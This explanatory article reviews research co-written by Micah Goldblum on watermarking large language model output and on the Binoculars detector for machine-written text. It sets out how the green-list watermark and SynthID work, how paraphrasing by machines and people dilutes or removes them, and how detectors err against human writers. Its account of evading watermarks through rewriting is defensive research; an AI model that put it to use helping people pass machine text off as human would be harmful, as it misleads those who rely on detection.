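# Micah Goldblum's work on watermark reliability and the detection of machine-written text

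## The dispute of early 2023 over whether machine-written text can be detected

Micah Goldblum is an assistant professor of electrical engineering at Columbia University who works on machine learning, including its safety and security. He co-wrote two papers on distinguishing human writing from the output of large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that a model leaves in its text, survives rewriting. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector for machine-written text that has no watermark.

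Goldblum's curriculum vitae lists a doctorate in mathematics from the University of Maryland (2020), a postdoctoral post at New York University from September 2021 to June 2024, and a position at Columbia since July 2024. Columbia University's short biography, *Micah I Goldblum*, names Tom Goldstein and Wojciech Czaja as his collaborators at Maryland. Goldstein is the last author of both detection papers, and most of the other authors were also at Maryland. Goldblum, then in New York, is ninth of ten authors on the watermark reliability paper and sixth of eight on Binoculars. In this field the first-listed authors have usually done most of the work, so his positions suggest a supporting or advisory role. He had no part in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), which introduced the watermark in January 2023.

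In both papers, Goldblum took a side in a dispute over whether machine-written text can be reliably detected. The dispute began in the spring of 2023, and much of it took place within the Maryland computer science department.

### How researchers score a detector

A detector gives each text a score and labels everything above some threshold as machine-written. Its true-positive rate is the share of machine-written texts that it labels correctly. Its false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it labels as machine-written. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

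To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate and measure the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC equals the chance that the detector scores a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC can obscure how often accusations are false, which matters most to a person under suspicion. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives the example of a detector with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, applied to 10,000 essays, 100 of them written by a machine. The detector flags 95 machine-written essays and 495 essays by people, so about five in six of its accusations are false.

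### Methods that need the model's owner, and methods that do not

Some methods work only if the company that runs the model acts while the text is being produced. Watermarking is one of them. Another is retrieval, which Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed in March 2023. The company stores every output of its model in a database. When somebody submits a suspect text, the system looks for the stored output closest to it in wording or meaning, and flags the text if the match is close enough. With 15 million stored outputs and a false-positive rate of 1%, the method still caught 97% of paraphrased outputs in one collection and 80% in another, though it worked poorly on passages much shorter than 50 tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which a language model reads and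 writes.)

Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT would need five terabytes of storage a month, which is a minor obstacle. Privacy is a larger one, since the company has to keep everything its model writes for anyone. The method also cannot cover models that people download and run themselves. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) added that a malicious teacher could abuse the method by asking the model to paraphrase a student's honest essay. The paraphrase would enter the database, and the student's original would then match it.

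Post-hoc detection needs only the finished text and no help from the model's owner. The leading post-hoc method of early 2023 was *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023), in which a second model produces up to a hundred slightly altered copies of a passage. If the suspected model assigns the original a clearly higher probability than the copies, the passage probably came from that model. On fake news articles from a 20-billion-parameter model, DetectGPT reached an AUC of 0.95, against 0.81 for the best earlier method of its type. However, it works best with probabilities from the suspected model itself, which ChatGPT's interface did not supply.

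Post-hoc methods are appealing because they can be used on text from any model, while watermark detection requires the model's owner to have installed a watermark. Goldstein conceded this limitation in the University of Maryland's *Researchers Develop and Test AI Text-Detector Tools*, saying that watermarking could succeed in the real world only if companies such as OpenAI agreed on a standard implementation.

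### The green-list watermark

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 or more, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws the next token at random according to them. The watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues interferes between the scores and the draw:

1. A keyed function turns the preceding token (or, in later variants, several preceding tokens) into a number, which seeds a random number generator.
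2. The generator splits the vocabulary in two. A fraction γ of the tokens becomes the "green list" for this position, and the rest becomes the "red list".
3. The program adds a fixed amount δ to the score of every green token.
4. The model converts the adjusted scores into probabilities and draws the next token as usual.

Readers don't notice the watermark, because the green list changes at every position and no word is green everywhere. The watermark's effect on each word depends on how open the choice was. With δ = 2, each green token's odds against a red one rise by a factor of e², about 7.4. If all tokens were equally likely and a quarter of them were green, the chance of drawing a green one would rise from 25% to about 71%. But if the model gives "Obama" a probability of 99% after "Barack", the word keeps a probability of about 93% even when it is red and every alternative is green.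 This protects the quality of the text, but it also means that predictable passages, such as standard computer code or a memorised quotation, carry very little of the watermark.

Detection needs the key but not the model. The detector recomputes the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. Someone who wrote without knowledge of the lists should hit green about γ of the time, so in a text of T tokens chance gives γT. The z-score states how many standard deviations the actual count lies above that:

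z = (green count − γT) / √(γ(1−γ)T)

A text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25 would contain about 50 green tokens by chance. If the detector counts 90, then z = (90 − 50)/√37.5, or about 6.5. A human writer would reach that count by luck less than once in a billion texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested flagging a text when z is above 4, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. In this example, 75 green tokens would be enough to exceed that threshold.

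That false-positive rate is calculated, whereas a post-hoc detector's rate has to be estimated from samples of human writing, which may not resemble the next writer's. The calculation assumes that each token is an independent draw. A text that repeats one phrase many times breaks this assumption, because the same pair of tokens gets the same colour every time. The remedy in the January paper is to count each repeated pair once. In its tests on unaltered passages of 200 tokens (with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2), the detector caught 98.4% at the threshold of 4, and the misses were mainly predictable text.

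### The case that detection must fail

In March 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues challenged the detection of machine-written text in general, with experiments and a theorem. In the experiments, repeated machine paraphrasing defeated detectors of every kind. The theorem concerns the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. Humans produce each possible text with some probability, and so does the machine. TV is half the sum, over all possible texts, of the absolute differences between these two probabilities. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

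The proof has few steps. For any detector at any threshold, the true-positive rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most TV. So the best conceivable curve starts at a height of TV, climbs in a straight line, and stops at 1. The area under that curve gives the bound:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) is 0.2, no detector can have an AUC above 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. The limit is worse for anyone who cares about false accusations, because at the same distance a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% can catch at most 21% of machine texts. Catching 90% at that rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

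The inequality holds for any two distributions and any detector. The pessimism about detection comes from a further assumption, that better models imitate people more closely and so push TV towards zero. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can measure TV well for real text, and they supported the assumption indirectly. In an artificial language with sequences of three tokens, and in estimates for the GPT-2 family of models, larger models came closer to the text they had learned from.

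Mitchell and colleagues replied that DetectGPT still did well on the largest public models, and that the total variation distance between human and machine text might therefore have little to do with scale. But in their own results, DetectGPT's AUC on news articles was lower for larger models, at 0.99 for a model of 1.5 billion parameters, 0.95 for one of 20 billion, and 0.84 for two of about 175 billion. Their other argument seems stronger now. Companies train chat models further on human ratings of their answers, which is a different aim from imitating human text, so a more capable model need not sound more human. Hans and colleagues, Goldblum among them, later argued similarly that a perfect imitator of human writing would be undetectable by definition, but that detectors work, which is evidence that current models imitate it imperfectly.

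### The reply that more text is enough

In April 2023 a second Maryland group responded with *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023), which accepted the bound but applied it to collections of posts instead of single posts. A platform that suspects an account of being a bot may have hundreds of its posts to examine. The relevant distance is then between whole collections, and it grows with the size of the collection.

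For example, suppose that people use a certain turn of phrase in 50% of their posts, a model uses it in 60%, and their writing is otherwise the same. For a single post, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.1, which limits the AUC to about 0.6, little better than chance. Over 100 posts from one account, the expected counts are 50 and 60, and a cut-off halfway between them misjudges about one account in six. Over 1,000 posts, the expected counts are 500 and 600, and the same rule misjudges fewer than one account in a thousand.

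Chakraborty and colleagues proved more generally that, as long as the distributions of human and machine text are not identical, the total variation distance (TV) between collections of n independent texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. They put the number of texts needed for a given AUC on the order of (1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − AUC)), where TV is the distance for a single text. Halving that distance therefore quadruples the number of texts needed.

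The result has its own assumptions. All the texts must come from the same source, which excludes an account shared by a person and a model. The texts must also be independent. A second theorem relaxes this requirement but needs more text, since sentences on one topic partly repeat each other's evidence. The proof also assumes an ideal detector that uses the exact probability of each text under both sources, and nobody has such a detector. Schnell points out that human writing does not even have a single distribution, because a schoolchild in an examination and a scientist writing in a second language are different sources.

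The experiments lend the theory some support. When Chakraborty and colleagues gave a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one, its AUC rose from 73% to 97%. They also estimated that the best possible AUC rises from 58% when comparing single words to 97% when comparing six-word sequences. I would give that estimate less weight on its own, because few six-word sequences recur in the 500 passages they used, and two sets of human text might also look very different by this measure.

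### Why both results can be true

The two sides were answering different questions, as their public remarks show. In the University of Maryland article, Soheil Feizi, the senior author of the pessimistic paper, said, "You can never reliably say that this sentence was written by a human". Furong Huang, who led the reply, spoke of analysing whole paragraphs and documents. Goldblum had written papers with both. The pessimistic paper's bound limits how well any detector can do at a given distance between human and machine text, and the reply describes how that distance grows as evidence accumulates. Schnell sees no contradiction, but cautions that while a longer text never makes the best detector worse, it helps only if the added part also differs between the two sources. If a model wrote exactly like a person after its first paragraph, for example, further pages would not help detection.

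Watermarks and retrieval largely escape the pessimistic argument because neither depends on the model writing worse than a person. A watermark deliberately moves the machine's distribution away from the human one, and Sadasivan and colleagues conceded that for a watermarked model TV, and with it the bound, can be close to 1. Krishna and colleagues claimed that retrieval contradicts the impossibility result, which is an overstatement because the inequality still holds. But a detector with the database can check whether the model has produced a given text, and a human is unlikely to have written the same text by coincidence.

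What remained was the attacker who rewrites the text and so pushes the distance back down. Here the June 2023 paper with Goldblum sided with the optimists. Kirchenbauer and colleagues cited the reply in support of their expectation that rewriting would raise the number of tokens needed for detection without removing the watermark altogether. Their formula follows from the z-score. If a rewritten text contains green tokens at a rate of γ(1 + ε), where ε is the excess over chance, the count reaches a threshold z after about

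T = z²(1 − γ) / (γε²)

tokens. The excess enters as a square, as TV does in the theorem on collections of texts. With γ = 0.25 and a threshold of 4, a text that is 45% green needs 75 tokens. At 30% green it needs 1,200, and at 26% it needs 30,000, more than almost any essay or post contains. At 25% no length is enough. The promise of detection "given enough text" is therefore only as good as the excess that a real paraphrase leaves behind, and no theorem supplies that number.

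## Whether watermarks survive rewriting: the 2023 experiments and later tests

Kirchenbauer and colleagues designed their June 2023 experiments to measure how much of a watermark survives rewriting. They expected rewriting to dilute the watermark rather than remove it, so they argued that researchers should judge a detector by how many tokens it needs to detect the watermark, not by its accuracy on texts of one length.

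Part of their case is that it is hard to paraphrase a page without reusing any of its phrases. A rewriter without the key cannot see which tokens are green, and a reused phrase mostly keeps its colours because the tokens that determine them are copied with it. The authors also count reused long words, which often consist of several tokens. These probably contribute less, since the beginning of a long word usually determines the rest and leaves the watermark little room to influence it.

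Detecting the watermark takes about T = z²(1 − γ) / (γε²) tokens, where z is the threshold z-score, γ is the share of green tokens expected without a watermark, and ε is the relative excess of green tokens. The formula follows from the text's expected z-score, ε√(γT / (1 − γ)). Because ε is squared, halving it quadruples T. For a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the threshold is a z-score of about 4.26. With γ = 0.25, a text of 800 tokens (roughly 600 English words) reaches it if 31.5% of the tokens are green. With half that excess, or about 28.3% green, the text would have to be 3,200 tokens long.

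The formula gives the length at which the expected score meets the threshold. Individual texts' scores vary around that expectation, so at 800 tokens about half of them would score below the threshold. To catch 95% of texts with the same underlying excess, the detector would need about 1,600 tokens.

### Paraphrase by machine

For most experiments, Kirchenbauer and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an open model from Meta. The model continued passages of web text with a watermark of γ = 0.25 and δ = 2. They assumed an adversary who knows that the text is watermarked but does not know the key, the size of the green list, or how many preceding tokens determine the list.

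The researchers then had two programs rewrite each text in full: GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and Dipper, an 11-billion-parameter model built for paraphrasing. They tried several instructions for GPT-3.5 and kept the one that worked best.

The AUC was above 0.999 before paraphrasing. For texts of about 200 tokens, paraphrasing lowered it by 0.05 to 0.15, leaving it above 0.85. For texts that began at 600 tokens, the AUC stayed above 0.9, even though Dipper shortened them to about 500 tokens and GPT-3.5 to about 300. GPT-3.5 tended to summarise long passages, which weakens detection because the detector has fewer tokens to count and fewer of them come from the original.

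A detector with an AUC of 0.9 can still miss most rewritten texts when its threshold is set to make false accusations rare. If the scores of human and rewritten texts follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.9 means that the two averages lie about 1.8 standard deviations apart. The detector would then catch about 30% of the rewritten texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, and fewer than 1% of them at a rate of 1 in 100,000. Real scores may not follow this pattern exactly, but the calculation shows that a watermark can be measurable across many texts and still be too faint to identify a single text reliably.

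### Rewriting by people

In the human study, 14 graduate students rewrote watermarked answers to questions from a Reddit forum, trying to remove the watermark while keeping the meaning and length. The answers came from Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained for conversation. All the students were paid, and the best could win one of three $100 gift certificates. Every student's rewrites scored well above the level expected of an expert paraphrase on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning.

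The students weakened the watermark more than either program did. Detecting it in their versions took about 800 tokens on average, at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Kirchenbauer and colleagues concluded that even people trying to remove the watermark could not reliably do so over 1,000 words.

That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. The figure of 800 tokens is an average over writers, and detection would have taken about 3,200 tokens from a writer who left half the average excess of green tokens. The study also started from an unusually strong watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues report in their appendix that they set δ to 4 instead of 2, selected passages that already had a z-score above 9, and pooled the scores for each writer. A δ of 4 multiplies a green token's odds by about 55, compared with 7.4 for a δ of 2. With the standard watermark and unselected text, the average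 would presumably have been well over 800 tokens.

### Watermarked passages inside human documents

People also paste machine-written passages into their own documents. The copy-paste test imitates this by placing watermarked passages inside a longer human-written text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues varied the share of watermarked text (25% or 10%) and the number of passages (one or three). For example, a 1,000-token document with a 10% share split into three passages has about 33 watermarked tokens in each.

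Text surrounding a watermarked passage lowers the detection score. If a 600-token document contains a passage of 150 watermarked tokens, 45% of them green, the passage has 67.5 green tokens on average, 30 more than expected by chance. Over the whole document, the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75 × 600), or about 10.6, so z is about 2.8. Over the passage alone, the standard deviation is 5.3 and z is about 5.7.

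Goldblum and his coauthors therefore built a second detector, WinMax, which computes the z-score for every continuous span in the document and reports the highest. It can be used without knowing in advance where the machine-written passage begins or ends.

Searching so many spans makes a high score by chance much more likely. A document of 600 tokens has 180,300 continuous spans, and a run of just seven green tokens already has a z-score of 4.6. Such a run appears by chance in about 3% of human-written texts of that length, so the old threshold of 4.26 would produce thousands of times more false accusations than intended. Dividing the permitted error rate equally among all the spans would raise the threshold to about 6.4, too high to detect the passage in the example. It is better to set the threshold by running the detector on human-written text, because overlapping spans share some of the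 same evidence and the scores of very short spans do not follow the bell curve.

Luo, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes*, address the related problem of a detector that rechecks a text after every new token. Their method keeps a running score. If the text has no watermark, the chance that the score ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often it is checked. For a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the detector would wait until the score reached 100,000. They developed the method for a different watermark, and it scores a text from its start, whereas WinMax also has to search for the starting point.

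Kirchenbauer and colleagues give two conflicting accounts of the copy-paste results. Their introduction puts the AUC above 0.95 for 150 watermarked tokens in a document of 600, which is a share of 25%. Their results section, also referring to 25%, puts it below 0.85 at 600 tokens and below 0.7 at 200. The chart behind these statements has separate bars for the 25% and 10% shares. The dilution arithmetic indicates which figures belong to which, if watermarked text is again 45% green and the scores follow bell curves of equal width:

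| Watermarked share | Document length | Expected z over the whole document | Expected AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 200 tokens | 1.6 | 0.88 |
| 25% | 600 tokens | 2.8 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 200 tokens | 0.7 | 0.68 |
| 10% | 600 tokens | 1.1 | 0.79 |

The introduction's figure fits the 25% share. Both figures in the results section fit the 10% share, so "25%" there is probably a slip.

### Was watermarking "the most reliable approach"?

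Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared watermarking with retrieval, DetectGPT and RADAR, a classifier trained against a paraphrasing program to recognise rewritten text. Each text had 1,000 tokens before the attack. They called watermarking "the most reliable approach in our study".

Retrieval matched or beat watermarking on text paraphrased by either GPT-3.5 or Dipper, as Krishna and colleagues had found earlier. RADAR did reasonably well, and DetectGPT did poorly throughout. Watermarking did better on the copy-paste test, where it beat both retrieval and RADAR at false-positive rates below 10%. WinMax's advantage was clearest when only 10% of the document was watermarked.

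The design of the comparison explains some of this lead. The retrieval system measured how closely the whole document resembled a stored output, so every added human sentence lowered the match. WinMax could search for the watermarked passage, and a retrieval system that searched passage by passage would presumably have performed better. RADAR could read only 512 tokens, so it could miss a passage inserted later in the document. The lowest false-positive rates in the comparison are also uncertain. According to the paper, each curve uses more than 500 human-written texts, and with 500 texts a single false alarm is a rate of 0.2%.

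The copy-paste test is still fair, since mixing one's own writing with a model's is an ordinary way to use a chatbot. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's: watermarking was the best of the four methods at finding machine-written passages in human documents, while retrieval was at least as good at recognising a paraphrase. A model's owner could use both together.

### SynthID-Text and watermarking at scale

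The first large deployment used a different watermark. In May 2024, Google DeepMind announced in *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) that it was bringing text watermarking to its products. Dathathri, See and colleagues described the method, SynthID-Text, in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024), published in *Nature* that October. Axios reported the method's release as open-source software the same week in *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024).

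The green-list watermark raises the probability of some tokens and lowers that of others. SynthID-Text has a mode that avoids this distortion by changing only how the model makes its random choice. Lattimore (2026) explains the principle in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, using an older scheme of the same family that Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022. In Aaronson's scheme, a keyed function assigns every token a number between 0 and 1, and the model picks a token using both these numbers and its own probabilities. Averaged over all possible numbers, each token is exactly as likely to be chosen as it would be without a watermark.

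The detector recomputes the numbers and checks whether the chosen tokens have unusually high ones. For instance, if two words are equally likely, the model picks the one with the higher number, so the chosen word's number averages 2/3, compared with 1/2 in unwatermarked text. If only one word is possible, its number doesn't help detect the watermark, so predictable text is as much of a problem here as for the green list.

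Text quality had been a main obstacle to deployment, and Google tested it on live users. According to Nature Asia, an evaluation of about 20 million Gemini chatbot replies found no loss of quality in SynthID-Text's non-distorting mode. The watermark was also easier to detect than earlier ones on several public models. In *VOW*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say SynthID has been used on more than ten billion pieces of content. They also point out that anyone who wants to check a document has to upload it to a portal Google operates.

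Better detectors can reduce the number of tokens needed to detect a watermark. For Aaronson's scheme, the original analysis guaranteed detection after a number of tokens proportional to 1/H², where H is the average uncertainty (entropy) about the next token. Lattimore replaced the detector's scoring rule and proved a better guarantee, though both guarantees apply only to unaltered text. Suppose the model has one nearly certain option at each step and one alternative with a small probability β. Halving β nearly quadruples the length required by the old guarantee but only about doubles the length required by the new one. Lattimore also proved that no watermark detectable without access to the model could do much better, assuming that the model's next-token probabilities vary independently from one position to the next.

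### Later tests of rewritten text

Tests from 2026 are much less favourable to watermarks on rewritten text. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) examines whether a watermark could serve as evidence in an investigation. Its experiments covered the green-list watermark, a variant called Unigram that keeps one green list for the whole text, and SynthID-Text. After one paraphrase with freely available tools, every green-list and Unigram text in which the detector had found a watermark fell below the detection threshold, as did 58 of 59 such SynthID texts.

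The SynthID result is weak evidence about Google's own system. The experimenters used a version from MarkLLM, a research toolkit, and it detected only about 20% of watermarked texts before any rewriting. It also flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts that had never carried a watermark, a false-positive rate of 5.4%. With so many errors of both kinds, the detector was probably badly configured. However, *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* also cites a separate 2025 test in which SynthID's true-positive rate fell to 49.8% after paraphrase and 23.2% after translation.

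The total loss of the green-list watermark is compatible with the 2023 results because the two measurements differ. The 2023 figures for machine paraphrase are AUCs, which measure how often a watermarked text scores higher than an unwatermarked one. An investigator needs one particular text to pass a strict threshold. The bell-curve calculation showed that a detector with an AUC of 0.9 can miss almost every watermarked text at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

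Other researchers have tested more severe rewriting. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) tests green-list text after up to eight successive paraphrases, at lengths from 300 to 1,500 tokens. Under the token-count formula, if every round halved the remaining excess of green-list tokens, each round would quadruple the text length needed for detection, and eight rounds would multiply it by 65,536.

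Some newer watermarks work at the sentence level. They place the pattern in the choice of whole sentences, usually according to their meaning, so replacing a word with a synonym does less damage. *AliMark* (2026) presents one such method and compares it with four other sentence-level watermarks and four token-level ones, including SynthID-Text. Its experiments also cover rewrites that change the structure of a text, which matters because merging or splitting sentences disturbs a sentence-level pattern. But the experiments used two sentence-by-sentence paraphrasers, Dipper and GPT-3.5, so they give no direct evidence about the far stronger models available in 2026.

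*LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) describes a different method, which alters the model's internal activity while it writes and later checks the text for traces of that change. In its developers' own test, this signal survived Dipper better than the green-list watermark did, particularly in free-form writing. The method did slightly worse when the developers also paraphrased the human texts, because paraphrased human writing looked more like marked text. People who polish their own prose with a rewriting tool may therefore be more likely to have it mistaken for machine-written text.

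Luan and colleagues ran the most relevant recent test, since their rewriters included GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model. Their scheme, VOW, is a version of the green-list watermark that lets an organisation check a document without showing it to the model's owner. With a threshold set for 1 false positive in 100,000, VOW detected 99.4% of unaltered 200-token texts. It wrongly flagged six of a million texts without a watermark, compared with about ten expected at that threshold.

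Paraphrasing substantially weakened every watermarking scheme that Luan and colleagues tested, and none remained reliably detectable. More generally, determined adversaries can remove or imitate watermarks. Luan and colleagues therefore use watermarks only for text that is still relatively intact, such as an organisation's internal reports and code.

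## Detection without a watermark: Binoculars from 2024 and its later tests

Binoculars, the post-hoc detector that Goldblum and his coauthors built, needs only the finished text and two freely available language models. It is zero-shot, meaning it needs no training examples from the model whose text it should detect.

### Why perplexity alone fails

Language models mostly write words that other language models would also assign a high probability, while people choose unlikely words more often. Some early detectors therefore measured a text's perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts the text, and treated low perplexity as a sign of machine authorship.

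But the surprise also depends on the prompt that produced the text. Hans and colleagues give the example of a user who asks GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara (a large rodent) that is an astrophysicist. The reply describes a "Dr. Capy Cosmos" who studies black holes. This follows naturally from the prompt, but the detector receives only the reply, and without the prompt a rodent who studies black holes is very surprising. The passage therefore has high perplexity and looks human. A detector can just as easily mistake human text for machine text, since anyone who continues the sequence "1, 2, 3" with "4, 5, 6" produces text of very low perplexity.

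### The Binoculars score

Binoculars corrects for this by comparing how surprising the words are with how surprising a machine's words would be in the same places. It uses Falcon-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and Falcon-7B-Instruct, a version with further training in following instructions. Both models read the text, and at each position i they give every token v in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Let q_i(v) be Falcon-7B's probability and p_i(v) be Falcon-7B-Instruct's. For a text of L tokens x_1 to x_L:

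log-perplexity = −(1/L) Σ_i log p_i(x_i)

log-cross-perplexity = −(1/L) Σ_i Σ_v q_i(v) log p_i(v)

Binoculars score = log-perplexity / log-cross-perplexity

The log-perplexity measures how unlikely the text's words are, on average, under Falcon-7B-Instruct. The log-cross-perplexity measures how unlikely they would be, on average, if Falcon-7B had picked each next word. An unusual topic raises both numbers, so its effect largely cancels out in the ratio.

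The capybara passage has a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text, and a Binoculars score of 0.73. Its log-cross-perplexity is therefore 2.20/0.73, or about 3.0. The words were surprising, but less surprising than Falcon-7B's own choices would have been. Binoculars correctly labelled the passage machine-written because its score was below the threshold of 0.901. DetectGPT labelled it human, and the commercial detector GPTZero put the chance of machine authorship at 49.71%.

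Suppose, as a simpler example, that both models give one word a probability of 90% and another 10% at every position. The likely word has a surprise of 0.11 and the unlikely one 2.30, so the expected surprise is 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.33. A writer who always takes the likely word scores 0.11 / 0.33, or about 0.3. A writer who takes the unlikely word a tenth of the time has an average surprise equal to the expected surprise, and so scores 1.

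Human writing scores about 1 on average. The formula implies that text sampled at random from Falcon-7B's own probabilities would also score about 1, so Binoculars would classify it as human. The method therefore depends on chatbots favouring likely words more strongly than Falcon-7B's probabilities would suggest. Binoculars should have difficulty detecting text from a model that doesn't do this.

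### The 2024 experiments

Hans and colleagues first tested Binoculars on news articles, creative writing and student essays, with equal numbers of texts by people and by ChatGPT. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it caught 95% of the machine-written news articles, 93% of the creative writing and 98% of the essays. Falcon's perplexity alone caught 65%, 86% and 78% of them, respectively. These results are the basis of the paper's main claim, that Binoculars detects over 90% of ChatGPT's texts at that false-positive rate.

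Binoculars performed less consistently on text from other models. An appendix gives results for the same Falcon pair on what appear to be nine collections. Binoculars caught at least 92% of the machine text in seven of them, including the three from ChatGPT, but only 73% and 23% in the other two. The two low figures must therefore come from text that LLaMA-2 or Falcon wrote to continue human articles.

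The threshold for those figures could differ from one collection to the next. With the threshold fixed at 0.901, Binoculars detected 92% of GPT-3 samples and 89.57% of GPT-4 samples in Open Orca, a public collection of instructions and model answers. Asking the model to write like a pirate lowered detection by about one percentage point. But when Hans and colleagues sent Open Orca prompts to the March 2024 version of GPT-4, Binoculars detected 54 of 129 answers, or 42%. It detected 125 of 129 from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. The samples are small, but the gap between 90% and 42% for GPT-4 is too large to be chance, and it appeared within two months of the paper's release.

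Binoculars missed much of the machine-written text in Urdu, Russian, Bulgarian and Arabic, though it rarely mislabeled human writing as machine-written. Hans and colleagues suggested that a pair of models stronger in these languages would improve detection.

Binoculars also labelled 3 of 11 famous human texts as machine-written: the US Constitution (with a score of 0.76), Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech and a passage from the series *Cosmos*. Such texts appear so often in training data that language models can predict them almost word for word. Hans and colleagues describe the score as a measure of how likely a similar model is to produce a text. By that measure the machine label fits the Constitution, though it would still be wrong about who wrote it.

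The authors acknowledge that they tested only ordinary use of language models, not deliberate attempts to evade detection, and that they did not test source code. They also note that Binoculars gives no explanation for its verdicts, which a person under suspicion would want.

### Why Hans and colleagues judge detectors by rare errors

Hans and colleagues argue that false accusations do the most harm, and that researchers should therefore compare detectors by how much machine-written text each one catches at a very low false-positive rate. If a million students hand in essays they wrote themselves, a false-positive rate of 1% produces 10,000 false accusations, while a rate of 0.01% produces 100.

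The paper's results show that a detector can have a high AUC and still miss most machine texts at very low false-positive rates. On the student essays, perplexity from a LLaMA model had an AUC of 0.99 but caught only 42% of machine texts at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. One pair of Llama models tested in place of the Falcon models had an AUC of 0.997 on one collection but caught only 0.3%. A few human texts with very machine-like scores can cause this, because the threshold has to move past all of them.

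The argument is sound, but the paper tests too few human texts to establish a false positive rate of 0.01%. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that, a tester needs about 30,000 human texts without a single error, because a detector with a true rate of 0.01% has a 5% chance of making no errors on that many texts (0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.05). The news collection has 2,500 texts, and making no errors on them would be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.12%, or 1,200 false accusations per million human texts.

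In larger tests since then, Binoculars has come close to its claimed false positive rate on professional journalism. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) reports that it correctly classified 99.96% of about 17,000 *Washington Post* articles from 2012 to 2017, which means about seven false positives. GPTZero's accuracy was 99.88%.

Binoculars made many more errors on ordinary web pages. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) chose a threshold that gave a false-positive rate of 1% on a benchmark collection, then ran Binoculars on 1.34 million English pages from before 2022, nearly all of which must have been human-written. It flagged 3.0% of them. The rate was 6.9% for pages of 500 to 900 characters and 1.3% for pages of at least 1,800. Short texts are harder to classify because the score is an average over tokens, which varies more by chance when there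 are few tokens. Pages on .edu and .gov sites also had rates of nearly 5%, so a threshold that suits one kind of writing can be too loose for another.

### Non-native writers

The best-known objection to post-hoc detectors is that they mislabel the work of people writing in a second language as machine-written. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones.

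Liang and colleagues attributed this to vocabulary, since a writer with fewer words to choose from produces more predictable text. They tested this by asking ChatGPT to enrich the word choices in the TOEFL essays, which cut the false-positive rate to 12%. Simplifying the American essays raised their rate to 57%. The samples were small and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019, but changing the vocabulary in both directions is a persuasive test of the cause.

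Hans and colleagues responded by testing Binoculars on essays from EssayForum, a website where learners of English get help with their writing. Binoculars correctly identified 99.67% of the essays as human-written, both in their original form and after grammar correction, for a false-positive rate of 0.33%. This is far lower than the 61% from Liang and colleagues, but the two figures are not directly comparable because they come from different essays. A rate of 0.33% would still mean 3,300 false accusations per million essays, 33 times the rate in the paper's main claim.

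Much stronger evidence came in August 2026. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, obtained 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers from an editing company, each in its original form and as revised by a professional editor. They ran 13 detectors at their standard settings. On the manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, Binoculars wrongly flagged 0.0% of the originals and 0.1% of the edited versions. Fast-DetectGPT, a quicker relative of DetectGPT, flagged 25% and 32%. A detector that used only the likelihood of the text, which is perplexity in another form, flagged 99.8% of the originals. Its threshold clearly did not suit academic prose, an error of the kind that dividing by cross-perplexity should prevent.

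One of the three authors works for the editing company, but the company has no obvious stake in Binoculars. More importantly, half the manuscripts were longer than 950 words, so the result may not hold for a short examination answer. The low error rate also doesn't measure how much machine text Binoculars would catch.

### Newer models and edited text

*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) was the first large independent comparison, a benchmark with more than six million machine-written texts from 11 models. With every detector set to a false-positive rate of 5%, Binoculars caught 79.6% of unaltered machine text, compared with 85.0% for the commercial detector Originality.ai and 66.5% for GPTZero. Binoculars did particularly well at lower false-positive rates.

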